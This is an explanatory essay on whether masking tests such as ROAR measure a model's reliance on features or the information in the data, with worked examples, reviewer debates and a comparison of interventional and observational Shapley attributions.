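# Whether a model retrained on masked inputs is still the model being explained

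## Two questions that a masking test can answer

An attribution method takes a trained machine-learning model and an input, and scores each part of the input by how much it mattered to the model's output. The parts are pixels or patches in an image, words in a text, and columns in a table of patients or loan applicants. For images, people usually view the scores as a heatmap over the image. Many such methods exist, and they can give quite different scores for the same prediction, but nobody has the correct scores to check them against.

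An attribution should be faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Suppose a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that looks sensible but has little to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst case of all. People cannot detect the problem by inspecting the explanation, because they would have to know how the model works, and then they would not need the explanation.

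Researchers therefore test attributions by changing the input. Masking means replacing chosen features with a value meant to carry no information, such as a mean colour, random noise or a special mask token. In a deletion test, the researcher masks the features that the attribution ranks highest and records how far the model's accuracy, or its confidence in its original answer, falls. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out the general form of the test for images. They divided each image into blocks of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the blocks by the heatmap, and replaced the top 100, about 15.7% of the image, with random values one block at a time. After each step they recorded the classifier's score for the class it had first predicted. They graded the heatmap by the average drop in this score over all the steps and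 used a random ordering of the blocks as the baseline. They kept the classifiers unchanged throughout.

### The out-of-distribution objection

A photograph with squares of noise in it is out-of-distribution for a classifier trained on intact photographs, and the classifier may do badly on it for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) raise this objection to deletion tests in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that when accuracy falls after masking, the score does not separate the effect of lost information from the effect of the image being out-of-distribution.

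The same problem arises in tables, where the usual way to mask a column is to shuffle its values among the rows. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that if pregnancy status is shuffled in data that also record sex, the model has to evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women. They also ran a simulation with two features that had a correlation of 0.9, only one of which affected the outcome. They fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to 200 simulated points. These points lay along a diagonal because the two features rose and fell together, but shuffling scattered the test points over the whole square, including corners that had no real cases. In those corners the forest's predictions varied with the irrelevant feature, so that feature looked important.

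The forest does respond to the irrelevant feature in those corners, so the score is true of the forest, though mostly at points where no real case will fall. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) answer the objection similarly. They argue that the cause of a drop in a single trained model's confidence is unambiguous, because the output changed when the features were replaced. A model familiar with the masked input would be a different model with a different training history.

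They nonetheless think unfamiliar masks are a problem, because a reader may expect importance scores to reflect only what the model learned from data, and with such masks they don't. For example, a classifier might learn the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the one word in any input leaves only a mask token, which never occurred in the training data. Every importance score compares the model's output for a word with its output for that token, which depends largely on the model's random starting weights and its designers' settings.

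The usual remedy is to train on masked inputs, so that they are no longer unlike the training data. In ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), Hooker and colleagues train a new network this way, and they acknowledge that the network that produces the score is not the one that the attribution describes. The explained model, written f, is the one whose predictions the attribution is supposed to account for. The scoring model is the one whose performance on masked inputs determines the test result.

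### Reliance and informativeness

When there are two models, a masking test can estimate either of two quantities. Let S be a set of features, X_S their values, and X_rest the values of the other features. Let L be a loss, a number that is larger for worse predictions.

The reliance of f on S is the rise in f's own average loss when someone masks S:

reliance = E[L(f(X with S masked), Y)] − E[L(f(X), Y)]

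Here E is the average over the data, Y is the true label, and the weights of f stay fixed. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) define the closely related "model reliance" as a ratio of the two losses, using shuffling instead of masking. They note that the difference would also work. Reliance depends on the replacement value, since f may react differently to grey, black and noise.

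The informativeness of S is the rise in the lowest loss that any model could achieve when S is absent from the data:

informativeness = min over g of E[L(g(X_rest), Y)] − min over g of E[L(g(X), Y)]

This formula does not include the model f. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) makes nearly the same distinction between the predictive power that a given model derives from some features ("model-based") and the most that any model could derive from them ("universal").

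Log loss, a common choice, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The lowest possible average loss comes from stating the true probabilities given the features, and it equals the uncertainty about Y that remains once the features are known. If g may be any function and the researcher fixes S in advance, informativeness, the difference between the two minima, is therefore the conditional mutual information, I(Y; X_S | X_rest). Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The conditional version counts only the further reduction once the rest is known, so a feature that only repeats information in the others scores zero, however well it predicts by itself.

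### Two features and two models

A small example shows how much the two quantities can differ. The label y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Feature x1 matches y 90% of the time and feature x2 matches it 80% of the time, independently given y. Model A outputs x1 and model B outputs x2, each ignoring the other feature. The score is accuracy, so a fall in accuracy counts as a rise in loss.

| Explained model | Feature removed | Accuracy before removal | Same model, feature set to 0 | New model, trained without the feature |
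|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (outputs x1) | x1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A (outputs x1) | x2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B (outputs x2) | x2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B (outputs x2) | x1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With x1 set to 0, model A always outputs 0 and is right half the time. In the training data, 0 is an ordinary value of x1 and appears with both values of x2, so unfamiliar inputs don't explain this result. A model retrained without x1 learns to use x2 instead and reaches an accuracy of 0.8, which makes the loss of A's only feature look fairly mild.

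Model B's accuracy falls to 0.5 when x2 is set to 0, as it should for a model that uses only x2. But a model retrained without x2 learns to use x1 and reaches an accuracy of 0.9, which is higher than B's. A deletion test with retraining would therefore rate an incorrect attribution for B that ranks x1 first above the correct one, which ranks x2 first. The test favors larger drops in accuracy, and retraining gives an accuracy of 0.8 without x1 but 0.9 without x2.

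This can happen because the entries in the last column depend on which feature is removed and are the same for A and B. Informativeness can never be negative, because removing data cannot improve the best achievable accuracy. The apparent gain for B comes from subtracting one model's accuracy from another's. More generally, Fisher and colleagues note that refitting a model after dropping a variable gives a result that depends on two models, so it does not measure how much either of them relies on the variable. They call it "algorithm reliance" instead.

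The choice of loss matters too. Measured by accuracy, x2 has an informativeness of zero, because the best rule using both features follows x1 whenever they disagree and so scores 0.9, the same as x1 alone. Measured by log loss, x2 is worth about 0.10 bits and x1 about 0.36. Here x2 helps because it changes how confident one should be in the best guess, which is always x1. That guess is right 97% of the time when the features agree and 69% when they disagree.

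All of this assumes that S is fixed before the input is known. A deletion test uses the attribution to choose features separately for each input, and that choice can itself carry information. For example, a rule might mask x1 when x1 is 1 and mask x2 otherwise. A retrained model can then recover x1 perfectly from which feature is missing, and it scores 0.9 even though x1 is masked in half the inputs. This is called mask leakage, and when it occurs, the score no longer estimates the conditional mutual information of any fixed set of features.

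### How the scoring model can relate to f

Masking tests differ mainly in where the scoring model comes from, and there are five arrangements to keep distinct.

1. The scoring model has the same weights as f. Samek and colleagues worked this way, and the score is f's reliance under one particular kind of mask. Researchers can soften the out-of-distribution objection by drawing replacement values that fit the visible features, as Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose for tables. That changes the quantity. The score then reflects only the information that the other features do not also contain. If one draws x1 at random from the values that usually accompany the observed x2, model A falls to about 0.64 rather than 0.5, because the drawn values smuggle in some of what x2 carries. The drawing also needs a model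 of how the features depend on one another, so a second model comes back by another door.

2. The scoring model is f after fine-tuning, that is, after some further training on masked inputs that starts from f's weights. How much of f survives depends on how long the training runs. Early on, A may still output x1 and nothing else. Trained long enough, it will learn to read x2 whenever x1 is missing, and it will then score like a model built from scratch.

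3. The scoring model is a new one trained on the labels, as in ROAR. If training goes well and the masks leak nothing, the score estimates the best performance that the remaining features allow, and comparing it with the best performance on full inputs gives informativeness. The explained model then affects the result only through the attribution, which chose what to mask.

4. The scoring model is a new one trained on f's outputs, known as a surrogate. According to a proof in *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a general framework for explanation methods that withhold features, an ideal surrogate returns f's average output over the values that the hidden features might take given the visible ones. This holds for certain losses, and the choice of mask must be independent of the input. Hide x1 from a surrogate of model A and show it x2 = 1, and it will return 0.74, because A outputs 1 in 74% of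 such cases. A surrogate can therefore reproduce f's mistakes, which a model trained on labels has no reason to do. This fits the advice of Jacovi and Goldberg to keep correct labels out of tests of faithfulness, since an explanation should cover a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. But the surrogate of A gets to its answer through x2, which A never reads.

5. The scoring model is f itself, because its developers trained it with masks before deploying it. Hase and colleagues add a randomly masked copy of each example to the training batches of a text classifier, at an average cost of 0.7 points of accuracy over six datasets. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, likewise build masking into fine-tuning, so that the test can score the deployed model rather than a proxy. The price is that f is no longer the model that ordinary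 training would have produced. In the example, a model that has learned to cope with masks outputs x1 when it is visible and x2 when it is not. Masking x1 costs this model 0.1 in accuracy where it cost A 0.4, and for this model 0.1 is both its reliance on x1 and the informativeness of x1.

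## Remove and retrain: the 2019 benchmark and its reviewers' objection

ROAR is the best-known masking test that uses a new model, trained on the labels, for scoring. Hooker and colleagues presented it in 2019 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, which also published the reviews. One reviewer asked what anyone could learn about the old network from a new one's accuracy.

### The procedure

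The test starts with a trained ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network. The attribution method under test scores every pixel of every training and test image by its importance to this network. The researcher picks a percentage t and, in each image, replaces the t% of pixels with the highest scores by the mean value of each colour channel, so the mask differs from image to image. The researcher then trains a new ResNet-50 from random weights on the masked training images with their true labels. Lower accuracy on the masked test images counts in favor of the attribution method.

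Hooker and colleagues set t to 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and trained five networks at each setting to check that accuracy varied little between runs. They used three photo datasets: ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images of varied subjects, Birdsnap, with bird species, and Food 101, with dishes. They also ran a reversed test that keeps the top-ranked pixels and masks the rest. They built 540 masked datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

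Two other rankings served as controls. One was random, and the other came from a Sobel filter, a fixed formula that finds edges in a picture. Neither uses the trained network, so an attribution method that captures anything about the network should beat both.

The argument for retraining rests mainly on one comparison. A network that classifies 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly gets 0.5% right when random masks cover 90% of the pixels. New networks trained on images masked this way reach 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held enough information for that accuracy, and most of the original network's drop came from its inability to cope with masked images. This is a strong reason not to read the 0.5% as a measure of lost information. But the 63.53% measures what new networks learned to do with a tenth of the pixels, which the original network could not do.

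### Which methods beat a random ranking

Hooker and colleagues tested three basic methods. A gradient heatmap shows how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Integrated Gradients adds up such gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided Backprop computes the gradient but blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network. Three further methods run a basic method on 15 noisy copies of the image and combine the results. SmoothGrad averages the results, SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance.

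The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks on ImageNet, in percent.

| Ranking that chose the pixels | 10% masked | 50% masked | 90% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 |
| Sobel filter | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 |
| Gradient heatmap | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 |
| Guided Backprop | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 |
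| VarGrad, on gradients | 69.24 | 39.23 | 10.41 |

The basic methods do worse than the random ranking almost everywhere, though Guided Backprop does very slightly better at 10%. The gap is much wider on Birdsnap, where masking 90% of the pixels leaves an accuracy of 38.12% with the random ranking and 60.30% with Integrated Gradients. Plain SmoothGrad mostly does no better than the methods it is built on. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat the random ranking by a wide margin on all three datasets. Hooker and colleagues observe that these two seem to remove whole objects, while the others remove scattered pixels, but they leave the reason for the success to future work. Squaring a single map without averaging also helps a little. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) later blamed the poor scores on an unrealistic assumption in ROAR that the sign of an attribution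 can violate.

The reversed test went into the appendix because it hardly separated the methods. Networks trained on only the top tenth of the pixels according to Integrated Gradients reach 70.38% on ImageNet, against 63.60% for a random tenth. But networks trained on the bottom tenth also beat the random tenth, at 68.20%. With the Sobel filter, both the strongest edges (65.79%) and the flattest areas (65.94%) beat it too. It is odd that the flattest tenth is more useful than a random tenth, and the likeliest explanation is mask leakage. A Sobel mask traces the outlines in the picture, which a random mask does not, and a network can learn to read the pattern of masked pixels even though it cannot see what was under them. If that is right, the basic attribution methods may lose to the random ranking partly because their masks roughly outline the object. The experiments do not separate this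 effect from the information in the visible pixels.

### The sixteen-feature test

To check ROAR against a known answer, Hooker and colleagues generated artificial data with 16 features:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with y = 1 if z > 0 and y = 0 otherwise

The signal z determines the label, η is a noise term that all the features share, and ε is a separate noise term for each feature. The vectors a and d each hold 16 fixed numbers. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features contain the signal. The model being explained is linear and fitted by least squares. The test compares three orders of removal: the four informative features first, a random order, and the four informative features last.

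The worst possible ranking puts the informative features last. Removing the uninformative features first still lowers accuracy quickly if the model is not retrained, so the bad ranking looks good. With retraining, accuracy stays level until 75% of the features are gone and removal reaches the informative ones. Hooker and colleagues conclude that ROAR identifies the bad ranking and that the test without retraining does not.

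This holds for the data, but it is much less clear that it holds for the linear model. The shared noise η is present in every feature and is typically far larger than the signal. To read z, the model has to cancel η, and the twelve uninformative features are useful for this because they measure η. Solving the least-squares problem gives feature j a weight proportional to

a_j − c·d_j, where c = (a·d)/(|d|² + 0.01)

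For the twelve uninformative features a_j is zero, but the weight is then −c·d_j, which is not zero unless a·d happens to be.

Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. In the simplest case, given in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), x1 is the signal plus a disturbance and x2 is the disturbance alone. Then x1 − x2 recovers the signal exactly, so the model needs x2 even though x2 contains no signal. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) uses a medical example. A blood marker may have different normal levels in men and women, so a model diagnoses better when given the patient's sex, even if the disease is equally common in both. The paper distinguishes features that are statistically related to the target from features that influence the model.

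The original and retrained models can differ widely in accuracy on the sixteen-feature test. Suppose that a is 1 for each of the four informative features, and that d is 1 for every feature except the fourth, where it is −1. The linear model is then right about 85% of the time, but only 58% of the time when the twelve uninformative features are set to their mean. A new model fitted to the four remaining features gets 83%, because the fourth contains the shared noise with the opposite sign and can cancel it. This reproduces what Hooker and colleagues found, an early fall without retraining and almost none with it. But the fall to 58% correctly reflects how the original model works. The masked inputs are unusual, since η never vanishes from twelve features at once in the training data, yet the model fails on them because it subtracts those twelve features. A faithful attribution therefore has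 to give those features some credit, which the "ground truth" ranking does not.

The experiment shows that ROAR can recover which features are informative about the label. It was not designed to test whether ROAR recovers what a given model uses, and it used no attribution method. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* that the removal orders were written in advance. They reran the test on the same kind of data, using a linear model's weights as the attribution. Those weights are about as direct a description of the model as one can get, yet their ranking scored below the ground-truth order on ROAR. They explained the gap by redundancy among the informative features, and it closed when they recomputed the weights after each round of removal, a variant they call Recursive ROAR.

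### The defence by cases

Hooker and colleagues defend their use of a second model by considering how removing pixels may affect accuracy and arguing that ROAR behaves sensibly in each case.

If accuracy falls, Hooker and colleagues consider it very likely that the removed inputs were informative to the original model. Model B in the two-feature example is a counterexample, since it ignores x1 and yet new models do worse without x1. The inference also requires that the original model had learned to use whatever a new one would learn to use. There is some reason to believe this of two ResNet-50s trained on the same data with the same procedure, but much less to believe it of models in general. It could have been checked by training two identical networks from different random seeds and comparing their attributions, along with the last 10% of important pixels that ROAR finds for each, as the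 first of the paper's three NeurIPS reviewers suggested. The five runs per setting show that the networks reach similar accuracies, but not whether they use the same pixels to do so.

Accuracy may also hold steady because the original model made no use of the removed feature. Hooker and colleagues give the example of a linear model and a feature whose relation to the label is not linear. The defence works here, since a new linear model cannot use the feature either. It works less well for a feature that the original model could have used but did not, as with model B.

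The remaining possibility they discuss is redundancy, where accuracy holds because another feature contains the same information. They expect redundancy to appear in the curve as a sharp drop when the last copy is removed. The artificial data did show such a drop, but its prepared order kept the informative features together. A real attribution for a model that reads only one copy need not rank the other copies highly, so they may survive until nearly everything else has been removed. On Birdsnap, networks trained without the half of the pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients reach 66.65% accuracy, the same as on intact images, while removing a random half leaves 51.10%. The curve looks the same whether the attribution is poor, the attribution correctly identifies pixels that the original network used but a new network can do without, or the mask reveals the class,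 a possibility the defence does not consider.

Hooker and colleagues make one exception, for models that explicitly select features, such as a linear model with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. They warn that a retrained model could start using inputs that the original is known to ignore, and advise masking those inputs before any retraining. Two of the reviewers wrote that they did not understand this warning. An appendix adds the case of a decision stump, a rule that uses very few columns of a table. Suppose columns A and D contain the same information and the stump uses only A. A correct attribution ranks A first and D level with the columns of pure noise, so D may be removed last, and the retrained model stays accurate until then. A random ranking can remove both columns sooner and so appear better than the correct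 one. They suggest recomputing the attribution after each retraining to fix this, but considered it unnecessary for deep networks and thought it would take too much computation at their scale.

The 2019 paper exempts deep networks because, it argues, they let every input contribute to the prediction. But even without a formal mechanism for selection, a network can leave an input practically unused because training led it to rely on others. The paper's own finding that a random tenth of the pixels is enough for 63.53% accuracy makes this more plausible, since a network with so much duplicated information has little need to use all of it. The suggested precaution of masking in advance whatever the model ignores is only practical where the ignored inputs are easy to identify, as they are when a weight is exactly zero. In a deep network, identifying those inputs is the task attribution is meant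 to perform.

### The reviewers and the misleading corner

The second reviewer of Hooker and colleagues called the idea "simple, original, and clever", but noted that a retrained model will learn to use any redundant information that remains after the salient pixels are removed. People look at a salience map to learn how the model they have makes its decisions. Because ROAR trains many new models, it does not test whether the map is faithful to the original one. The reviewer asked for a clearer statement of what ROAR is supposed to measure. The first reviewer had read the paper as treating important information as whatever a classifier can use to predict the correct label, which is close to informativeness. The second reviewer's objection does not apply on that reading, but ROAR is then no longer a test of faithfulness.

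In their reply, Hooker and colleagues pointed to the passage where they admit that the two models differ, and promised to discuss this earlier in the paper. The area chair accepted the paper after what the decision calls an extensive and controversial discussion, and asked for significant changes to the exposition.

The second reviewer also gave the example of Decoy MNIST, from *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017). This dataset adds a grey swatch of 4 by 4 pixels to a randomly chosen corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training images the shade of the swatch depends on the digit, so a network can identify the digit from the swatch alone. In the test images the shade is random. The paper's network reached 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images, compared with 98% and 96% on ordinary MNIST. Gradient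 maps showed the swatch causing errors, such as the network taking a 7 for a 3. A map that highlights the corner is faithful here, and it shows what someone about to deploy the network most needs to see. The reviewer asked whether ROAR would score such a map lower than one that also highlights the digit.

ROAR would very probably rank the faithful map last of the three, because it rewards low accuracy after retraining. If the faithful map is used, the swatch is masked in every training and test image. The swatch sits in a random corner, so the mask's position reveals nothing about the digit. The new network has to learn from the digits, and its test accuracy should rise from 55% to about 96%. A map that highlights both the swatch and the digit leaves the new network almost nothing to learn from, and accuracy should fall towards the 10% expected from guessing. Random masks leave some pixels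 of most swatches visible unless they cover nearly everything, so the new network will still learn the misleading rule and do badly on the test images.

The authors answered that the swatches in the test set are random, and that the odd curve would be visible against the random baseline. A researcher would indeed notice it, since accuracy rises by about 40 points when the pixels ranked most important are removed. But noticing the curve doesn't tell the researcher how to interpret it, and by ROAR's own rule it indicates a very bad attribution. To interpret it correctly, the researcher must already suspect that the original network depends on something misleading. Here, the gap between 99.6% and 55% would have been reason to suspect that before anyone ran ROAR.

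A more serious problem is that the curve looks odd only because the test set has random swatches. Test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same shortcuts. If the shades in the test set matched the digits too, the original network would score above 99%, and new networks trained with the swatch masked would still reach about 96%. That drop looks unremarkable and even beats random masking at first. The map that also highlights the digit would still take accuracy down to about 10% and win easily, so the ranking would still be wrong, but the curve would no longer look odd. The reply does not answer the reviewer's question, which was about the order of two attributions rather than whether a result would look strange.

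The third reviewer raised a different worry, that ROAR might favor either coarse or fine maps, and asked for a test with a coarse method such as Grad-CAM, which computes its map from the network's last convolutional layer. The first reviewer had asked for the same test. Later work did find that blurring a map can improve its ROAR score.

### Tests that keep the original model

One of the responses came from a co-author of ROAR. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) set out to avoid both unfamiliar inputs and retraining by building images in which they knew which parts should matter more. They cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, making 1,000 images for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene. They trained one network to name the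 object and another to name the scene.

Yang and Kim checked that the objects matter a great deal to the object network and very little to the scene network, as they should. On scenes without the pasted objects, the object network's accuracy drops from 91.1% to about 10%, which is chance, while the scene network's rises slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. This is also a masking test on a fixed model, but unlike with ordinary photographs, the original scene behind each object is available, so removing the object leaves a natural picture instead of a grey hole. A good attribution method should give the object region a much higher score for the object network than for the scene network.

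Another of their experiments is similar to Decoy MNIST. They trained ten networks to classify scenes, with dogs appearing in one kind of scene for the first network, two for the second, and so on up to all ten. When only the bamboo forests have dogs, a dog is enough to identify the scene. That network recognised 97% of the bamboo forests with dogs and 78% of those without. The network that had seen dogs in every kind of scene scored 95% and 93%. An attribution method should therefore give the dog a high score for the first network and a low one for the last. Grad-CAM followed the change closely, while Guided Backprop kept highlighting the dog's outline almost regardless of which network it was explaining. A method does well in this test by exposing a shortcut, even though another network could classify the scenes without the dog.

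The results also differ from those of ROAR. Yang and Kim counted how often a method gave less weight to a pasted object than to the piece of scenery it covered, for a network to which the object was less important. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best, though the plain gradient was among the methods that had done worse than a random ranking in ROAR. These results do not contradict each other, because the two studies used different networks and images and tested different things. The plain gradient also did poorly at distinguishing the object network from the scene network, so it was not clearly the best method here either. The tests detect only features that receive too much credit, and Yang and Kim do not guarantee that a method that passes on their composite images will be correct on real ones. They argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones.

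Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) left ROAR out of a larger comparison, *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, because the methods they compare are meant to explain a specific model. They argue that ROAR can assess only attributions that describe how informative features are in the data, because a retrained model can use other parts of the image. They add that retraining does not guarantee that the masked pixels become uninformative, since the shape and location of the grey regions may still help the new model. This fits the puzzling figures for the Sobel filter.

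Gevaert and colleagues are justified in excluding ROAR, given what they wanted to measure, but deletion on the original model, which they use instead, has all the uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs that ROAR was meant to remove. They mask at most 15% of the pixels to limit this problem, and say that the exact effect of unfamiliar inputs on the scores is unclear. They also leave out Yang and Kim's composite images, because those metrics are tied to one dataset and users cannot apply them to their own model and dataset.

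The disagreement continues. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists ROAR under fidelity but notes that tests with retraining do not directly assess the original explanation of a specific input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still counts ROAR among the more defensible criteria of faithfulness because it explicitly controls for the change in distribution, which is true at least where the masks leak nothing. But under the same taxonomy, a faithful attribution should lower accuracy more than random masking does. For the network that reads the corners of Decoy MNIST, masking the pixels that a faithful attribution ranks highest and then retraining raises accuracy.

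## Explaining the model or explaining the data: loans, genes and variable importance

ROAR's reviewers disagreed about whether its scores describe a trained network or the data the network learned from. Researchers have the same disagreement about how to calculate attributions. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) describe it for Shapley values, one of the most popular kinds of attribution. Two ways of calculating these values can credit the same feature of the same model differently, and each has defenders who consider the other wrong. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on what the user wants to know.

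### Withholding a feature from a model

The Shapley value comes from the theory of games in which several players earn a joint payoff. The players join one at a time, and each receives credit for the rise in the payoff at the moment of joining. That rise depends on who has already joined, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

φ_i = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

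Here S is the set of players who joined before player i, and v(S) is the payoff S earns. In an attribution, the players are the features of one input and the payoff is the model's output. The credits add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output.

The difficulty is v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are known. A model needs a value for every feature, so v(S) has to be an average of f over possible values of the missing ones. Researchers take those values from one of two places:

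interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], with X_rest drawn from all the data

observational: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Suppose a model uses height and weight, and we know only that a person is 190 cm tall. The interventional version averages the model's output over the weights of everyone in the data, including very light people. The observational version uses only the weights of people who are 190 cm tall, and an ideal surrogate also learns to output this average. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

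A linear model shows the difference. Let f = x1 + 2x2 + 3x3, and take a case where all three features equal 1. Each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. x2 and x3 have correlation ρ, and x1 is independent of both.

In the interventional version, a missing feature averages 0 whatever the values of the others. Learning that x2 = 1 raises the expected output by 2 regardless of the order in which the features are revealed, and the credits are (1, 2, 3). For any linear model, the interventional credit of feature i is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean, β_i(x_i − μ_i).

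In the observational version, the order matters. If x2 comes before x3, learning that x2 = 1 also moves the expected value of x3 from 0 to ρ, so the expected output rises by 2 + 3ρ. If x3 comes first, the expected value of x2 is already ρ, and learning x2 adds only 2(1 − ρ). The credit for x2 is the average of the two, 2 + ρ/2. The same steps give x3 a credit of 3 − ρ/2, and the credit for x1 stays at 1. At ρ = 0.9 the credits are (1, 2.45, 2.55), so x2 and x3 look almost equally important even though x3's weight in the model is one and a half times x2's. If x2's weight were zero, x2 would still receive 1.35 and x3 only 1.65.

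### Janzing against Aas

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that crediting an unused feature is a mistake. In their example, f outputs x1, and x2 is a second binary feature that always equals x1. When both are 1, the output is 1/2 above its average. The observational version credits each feature with 1/4, while the interventional version credits x1 with the whole 1/2.

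Janzing and colleagues make a causal argument. An algorithm's inputs cause its output, and to find out what one input does, one sets it to a value and leaves the others alone. Selecting cases where the input already has that value is different, because the other inputs will then differ from their usual values too. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a real property of a person or object from the number entered into the algorithm, so they don't have to assume anything about which real properties affect which. Changing one entry doesn't change the others, so the missing entries keep their usual joint distribution, which gives the interventional formula.

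Lundberg and Lee, who proposed the SHAP method for calculating Shapley attributions in 2017, defined the attributions observationally. They found this definition hard to compute, so they approximated it with the interventional version, which is accurate if the features are independent. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) accepted the observational definition and looked for a better approximation. According to Chen and colleagues, Aas and colleagues drew the missing features from an estimate of their distribution given the known ones, for example a multivariate normal distribution. Janzing and colleagues object that this change makes SHAP worse, because they consider the interventional version to be the correct definition.

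The main argument for the observational side is that the interventional version feeds the model combinations of input values that cannot occur. In *Variable Importance Without Impossible Data*, Mase, Owen and Seiler argue that users cannot trust an explanation of a decision that depends on such inputs, and they recommend their own method, cohort Shapley.

Both objections apply to the example in which x2 always equals x1. If f outputs x1 and another model, g, outputs x2, the two models give the same output for every input that occurs. Observational credit is also the same for both, 1/4 for each feature, because its formula uses only inputs that occur. Interventional credit differs between f and g, but only because it uses the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, which never occurs in the data. The difference matters if that input could occur later, but not if one column is a permanent copy of the other.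 For example, if x1 and x2 are readings from two sensors and one sensor may break, an engineer needs to know which one the model uses.

### Mortality, loans and leukaemia

Chen and colleagues compared the two versions on three real datasets. The first came from a US health survey. They trained a linear model that used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference to predict which of 25,535 people would die within five years. The model was moderately accurate. Given one person who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 77% of the time.

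They then explained the same model with a fifth feature, body mass index (BMI), which the model had not been trained on. Interventional credit for BMI was zero. Observational credit was nonzero because BMI is correlated with features that the model does use, and those features received less credit as a result. Adding BMI to the features being explained therefore changed the observational explanation, even though the model was the same.

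The observational result is wrong as an answer to "does the model use BMI?", but it does measure how much a person's BMI reveals about the score the model will give them. Chen and colleagues suggest using it to look for bias, since a lender can remove a sensitive column from its data and still have a model that reproduces the column's effect through correlated ones. They add that checking the correlations directly could also reveal these stand-ins. Neither approach shows that the model would respond if only the sensitive column changed.

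The second study used records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict whether a borrower would default, and imagined that rejected applicants could change their records. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time from the top. After each change they recorded the predicted log odds of default, which a logistic regression calculates as a weighted sum of the features. The log odds fell much faster when the ranking used interventional Shapley values than when it used observational ones.

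This outcome was nearly certain in advance. Setting a feature to its mean lowers the log odds by β_i(x_i − μ_i), which is that feature's interventional credit. Setting features to their means in order of credit, largest first, therefore lowers the log odds as fast as any order can. Chen and colleagues explain their result in much the same way, so the study illustrates the definition more than it tests it.

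Reliance is still the right thing to measure in the loan example, because the applicant will face this model again, not one the bank has retrained without one of the columns. Retraining might show that defaults are almost as predictable without the number of open accounts, but an applicant whose score depends on that number would still gain by changing it. The changes in the example are less realistic, since closing an account may alter other entries in the record and nobody can set their age to the average.

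In the third study, by contrast, the data matter more than the model. Biologists often train a model to predict how patients' cells respond to a drug, then use it to find the genes responsible. They care about the genes and would readily use a different model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated the drug response so that they would know which genes determined it. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and defined the response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model with an L1 penalty that sets many weights to zero, and ranked the genes by their average absolute Shapley value.

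Both versions found more of the 40 genes than a random ranking, and the observational ranking found more than the interventional one at each position in the list. When several genes rise and fall together, a Lasso tends to keep a few and drop the rest, and a dropped gene gets no interventional credit even if it is one of the 40. It can still get observational credit through its correlation with the genes that the Lasso kept. Genes that have no effect but are correlated with one of the 40 also get observational credit, which could have made the ranking worse, but in these data spreading the credit helped more than it hurt.

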